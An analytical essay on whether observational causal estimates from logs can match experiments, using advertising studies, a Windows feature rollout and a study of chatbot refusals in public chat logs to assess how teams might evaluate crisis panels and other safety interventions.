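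An earlier Facebook comparison, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016, preliminary draft), had similar results. It covered 12 experiments in which adverts raised purchases by 57% on average. Estimates made without a control group were off by 173 to 661 percentage points, depending on the method. The most detailed data gave nearly the right answer in some campaigns, but in others the estimates were far too high or even too low. The researchers couldn't tell in advance which campaigns' estimates would be accurate. With 663 experiments, Gordon and colleagues did find some patterns. For example, errors were smaller for adverts aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but they remained large even in the better settings.

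### How much of this applies to a safety trigger

Platforms use predictions of people's behaviour to choose who sees adverts and crisis panels, and those predictions are related to the outcome. Facebook tries to show an advert to people who are likely to buy, which makes the advert look more effective than it is, whereas selection by a crisis classifier usually makes a panel look less effective.

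Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to missing data than to poor models. Each time someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction whose result depends on rival bids, remaining budgets and predictions that Facebook keeps updating. Advertising platforms typically don't keep these inputs, because there are billions of auctions a day. A crisis classifier's input, by contrast, is a conversation that the company already stores, and the company can easily save the score and threshold too. A safety team with a complete record of the trigger's inputs is therefore much more likely than an advertising team to have recorded every confounder. But overlap may be poor, which was less of a problem at Facebook, where chance events such as how far someone scrolled affected who saw an advert.

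The advertising experiments also defined treatment differently. A user counted as exposed after seeing the advert at any time during the experiment, and the median experiment lasted 30 days. People who spent more of that time online had more chances both to see the advert and to buy something. Most of the recorded features came from the Sunday before the campaign, so they could only partly predict this activity. A panel study avoids much of this problem if it starts each account's follow-up at its first qualifying message.

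Advertising effects are also very small. The median advert raised the share of people who completed an early outcome by 0.3 percentage points, and the share who completed a late one by 0.02 points. A bias of half a point would be larger than either effect, but small compared with an estimated effect of −6 points for a crisis panel. This advantage disappears if the outcome is as rare as a message with explicit suicidal intent.

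### A Windows feature with both volunteers and a random group

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) describes a test closer to a product team's usual situation. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of one group of devices. In a similar group, users had already turned the feature on themselves on 4.5% of devices. Young and Dillon tried to recover the experimental effect from this second group, where people who had turned the feature on tended to use their computers more than those who hadn't.

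Young and Dillon recovered the experimental result for one of two outcomes, a general measure of device performance. All five methods they tried, from linear regression to AIPW, gave 95% intervals that contained the experimental estimate, but only after they dropped the 32% of devices with extreme propensity scores and tuned the machine-learning models to the data. With badly tuned models, AIPW did no better than a raw comparison. They also averaged 50 runs of each nuisance model, although the variation between runs was much smaller than the standard error.

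Every method failed on the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The best estimate was a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment, and adjustment barely improved on the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. The product team had supplied the standard characteristics it uses in many analyses, and these predicted the targeted outcome poorly. Another possible reason is that the two groups received somewhat different treatments, since the volunteers had chosen the feature earlier and kept it on, while the experimental devices had it for only two weeks.

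A standard sensitivity analysis made the wrong estimate look more robust than the right one. For the general outcome, where the estimate was right, a confounder that explained 1.3% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could have reduced the estimate to zero. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong by 11 points, the confounder would have had to explain about 75%. The analysis measures how much confounding would bring an estimate to zero, so a large estimate can look robust even when it is far from the truth. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values that matter for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment.

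Benchmarking didn't reveal the error either. A confounder as strong as total device usage, the strongest one recorded for the general outcome, would have moved the estimate for the targeted outcome by only about 1 point. If confounding caused the 11-point error, the missing confounding was much stronger than any benchmark the researchers used. For a team comparing teens and adults, the value to test against is a difference of zero between the populations, or the smallest difference that would change the policy.

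### Did the differences between groups survive?

Young and Dillon also checked whether the volunteers' data could show how the effect varied, which is the closest test here to the comparison a safety team would make. They tested whether models with varying effects predicted AIPW scores on new data better than a constant effect did. In both the experiment and the volunteers' data, they detected variation in the effect on the targeted outcome but not in the effect on the general outcome.

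They then used the experimental data to divide devices into groups by specification, usage and manufacturer, and estimated the effect in the same groups from the volunteers' data. The order of the groups was the same in both. The sizes were not:

| Effect on the targeted outcome, in points | Experiment | Volunteers' data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the largest fall | −46.0 | −56.1 | −10.1 |
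| Group with the smallest fall | −22.6 | −41.4 | −18.8 |
| Gap between the groups | 23.4 | 14.7 | |

The bias was in the same direction in both groups but nearly twice as large in the second, so it didn't cancel out, and the estimated gap between their effects was more than a third too small. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact of how the researchers chose the groups. They selected them for how much their effects differed in the experiment, which tends to exaggerate the experimental gap.

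A company that could offer the feature to only one group would still have chosen the right one. This supports using logs to decide who should get an intervention first, although the evidence comes from one feature on one platform. It gives less support to claims about the size of the difference, such as "the panel prevents 4 more flagged messages per 100 teens than per 100 adults". Two populations with similar effects could also be ranked in the wrong order if their biases differed by 9 points, as they did here.

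Some companies use only experiments to estimate how an effect varies between users. At Snap, Shi and colleagues used tests that withheld certain kinds of advert from some users. From these they built 18 models that estimate, for hundreds of millions of people, how much each kind of advert reduces their use of the app. A company that ran many small experiments on the wording of its crisis panel could pool them in the same way.

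### Refusals in public chat logs

Kireyev's study of refusals is the closest to a study of a safety intervention on chat logs. It relies on the randomness in a model's replies. He used 354,127 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a public website where visitors could try different models in 2023. He analysed 15 models, some in more than one sample of conversations, which gave 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate.

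Within each combination, he kept conversations whose first message had a moderation score above 0.01, a low threshold that removes clearly harmless requests. He adjusted for that score and a 1,024-dimensional embedding using AIPW with boosted trees and five-fold cross-fitting. As a check, he compared refused prompts with near-duplicates that the same model had answered.

In seven of the 13 combinations, refusals reduced the share of users who wrote again by a statistically significant 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Adjustment changed the estimates substantially for some models. For Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted estimate was only 3 points, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue regardless of how the model responds.

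Accounting for repeat users mattered just as much. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to write again. Treating every conversation as independent gave a 95% interval of 6.0 to 10.3, but clustering by internet address made the standard error 6.55 times as large and widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2. The average address supplied about three conversations, so a small number of very heavy users must account for most of the increase in the standard error. Many of the extra messages were also empty. In this sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal had no text, and an empty message made the model try again, often successfully.

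Kireyev's worked example suggests that the boosted trees used to estimate propensity scores may smooth over differences between prompts that affect whether the chatbot refuses. Ten conversations began with the same request for a cartoon plot in which one character hypnotises her cousin, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine of them. The fitted propensity scores were 0.56 for one refused conversation and 0.50 for the answered one. To represent refused conversations, AIPW weights an answered one by e(X)/(1 − e(X)), which is about 1 at a score of 0.50 but 9 at a score of 0.90. However, ten conversations are too few to establish the true chance of refusal, and AIPW can tolerate a poor propensity model if the outcome model is good.

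The refusal labels add more uncertainty. A second classifier agreed with the first on 89% of replies. When Kireyev used only the second, the estimated loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant, although the largest losses remained.

### Did the same refusals affect two populations differently?

Kireyev studied GPT-4o in two samples from WildChat, one of general traffic and one that he enriched with risky conversations. A refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 7.6 percentage points in the first sample (95% interval 2.7 to 12.6) and by 2.9 points in the second (1.5 to 4.4). He describes the samples as two user populations and concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users, but he doesn't test whether the two effects differ.

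The two estimated losses differ by 4.7 points. If the samples are independent, the intervals imply a standard error of about 2.6 points for that difference. This puts it 1.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 9.9 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Without clustering by user, it would be 2.1 standard errors from zero and would look significant. The paper doesn't report whether the samples share users. If they do, these figures would change.

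GPT-4o mini, which Kireyev also studied in both samples, shows the opposite pattern. Its estimated loss was 1.0 point in general traffic and 4.9 points in the enriched sample, though neither estimate differs significantly from zero. If people in the enriched sample simply minded refusals less, the loss should be smaller there for both models.

The samples also differ in how many people would have written again anyway. Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors contains enough information to work out these rates for the refused conversations:

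| Model and sample | Would write again if answered | Wrote again after refusal | Loss, in points | Loss as a share of the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18.1% | 10.5% | 7.6 | 42% |
| GPT-4o, enriched with risky conversations | 10.0% | 7.1% | 2.9 | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini, enriched with risky conversations | 14.5% | 9.6% | 4.9 | 34% |

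In percentage points, GPT-4o's loss is 2.6 times as large in general traffic as in the enriched sample. As a share of the people who would have continued, it is only about 1.4 times as large. For GPT-4o mini, the proportional losses are almost the same in both samples. Much of the apparent variation between samples therefore comes from their different baseline rates.

The two samples also may not represent different kinds of people. Both come from the same website in overlapping months, and both analyses keep only conversations with a moderation score above 0.01. Among the remaining GPT-4o conversations, the median score is higher in general traffic (0.18) than in the enriched sample (0.14). The model refused 9% of these conversations in general traffic and 13% in the enriched sample. Differences in prompts, users or both could explain a difference in the average effect among refused conversations.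 To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to define the populations by a user characteristic, such as country, and compare effects for similar prompts.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of Bing Copilot, and that its later months contain many prompts built from identical templates, apparently sent by software. They therefore exclude everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Most of the period Kireyev studied for GPT-4o falls after that date, as does all of it for GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model he studied. A script that sends one prompt and collects the reply won't write again whether or not the model refuses. For GPT-4.1 mini in the enriched sample, Kireyev's figures imply that only about 1.6% of refused conversations would have continued after an answer. The estimated loss of 0.2 points is therefore weak evidence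 that people don't mind its refusals.

Even a perfect estimate of this outcome would not show whether refusals make anyone safer, because the study counts a user as lost whether they gave up on obtaining dangerous instructions or were in distress and left without ever getting help. Among users who wrote something after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get around the safeguards. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and users may react differently to the way newer ones refuse.

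### Direct applications to chatbots

Kireyev estimates a separate average for each model and sample, so his study uses neither a partially linear regression nor a structural mean model. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses either method to estimate how a safety intervention's effect differs between a chatbot's users. Companies may have done such analyses without publishing them.

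In the closest regression on public chat logs, Borah and colleagues studied questions that a chatbot asks to encourage exploration. They matched similar exchanges, then fitted an ordinary regression with a single coefficient for these questions in each dataset. After such a question, users' next messages were about 11 words longer in WildChat and 6 words longer in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared the datasets but didn't estimate how the association varies between users.

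Researchers have studied related interventions with experiments. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), for example, randomly assigned consenting Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot or not. It then measured their activity, the toxicity of their comments, and whether moderators removed their comments or Reddit suspended their accounts. It found no significant effect on any of these outcomes, even after combining all versions of the chatbot. These outcomes measure the behaviour that the intervention was meant to change, which a count of further messages does not.

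*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a chatbot's persona. It compares effects by users' purpose in their first session, such as completing a task or socialising. If the persona influenced that purpose, the purpose would be unsuitable as an effect modifier, so the study checked whether the mix of purposes differed between the experimental groups. It found no significant differences. A safety team should make the same check if it groups users by something recorded after a panel could have appeared.

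An experiment on a chatbot's general behaviour also measures a different effect from a comparison of single replies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a policy that governs a whole conversation from the effect of one message in a particular context. For instance, a policy of encouraging civil discussion may also make the chatbot seem more expert and the conversation longer. Kireyev's estimates concern a single refusal at the start of a conversation, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if a company changed its refusal policy for whole conversations.

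Microsoft's design would suit a crisis panel. A company could randomise the panel for some accounts with borderline risk scores and keep its usual trigger for the others. An analyst who hadn't seen the experimental results would estimate the teen and adult effects from the ordinary log, using the same range of scores. The company could then compare each effect, and the difference between them, with the experimental results. For this to work, the usual trigger must show the panel to some accounts at those scores and not to others, and the experiment must be large enough to measure the difference between teens and adults as well as the average effect.
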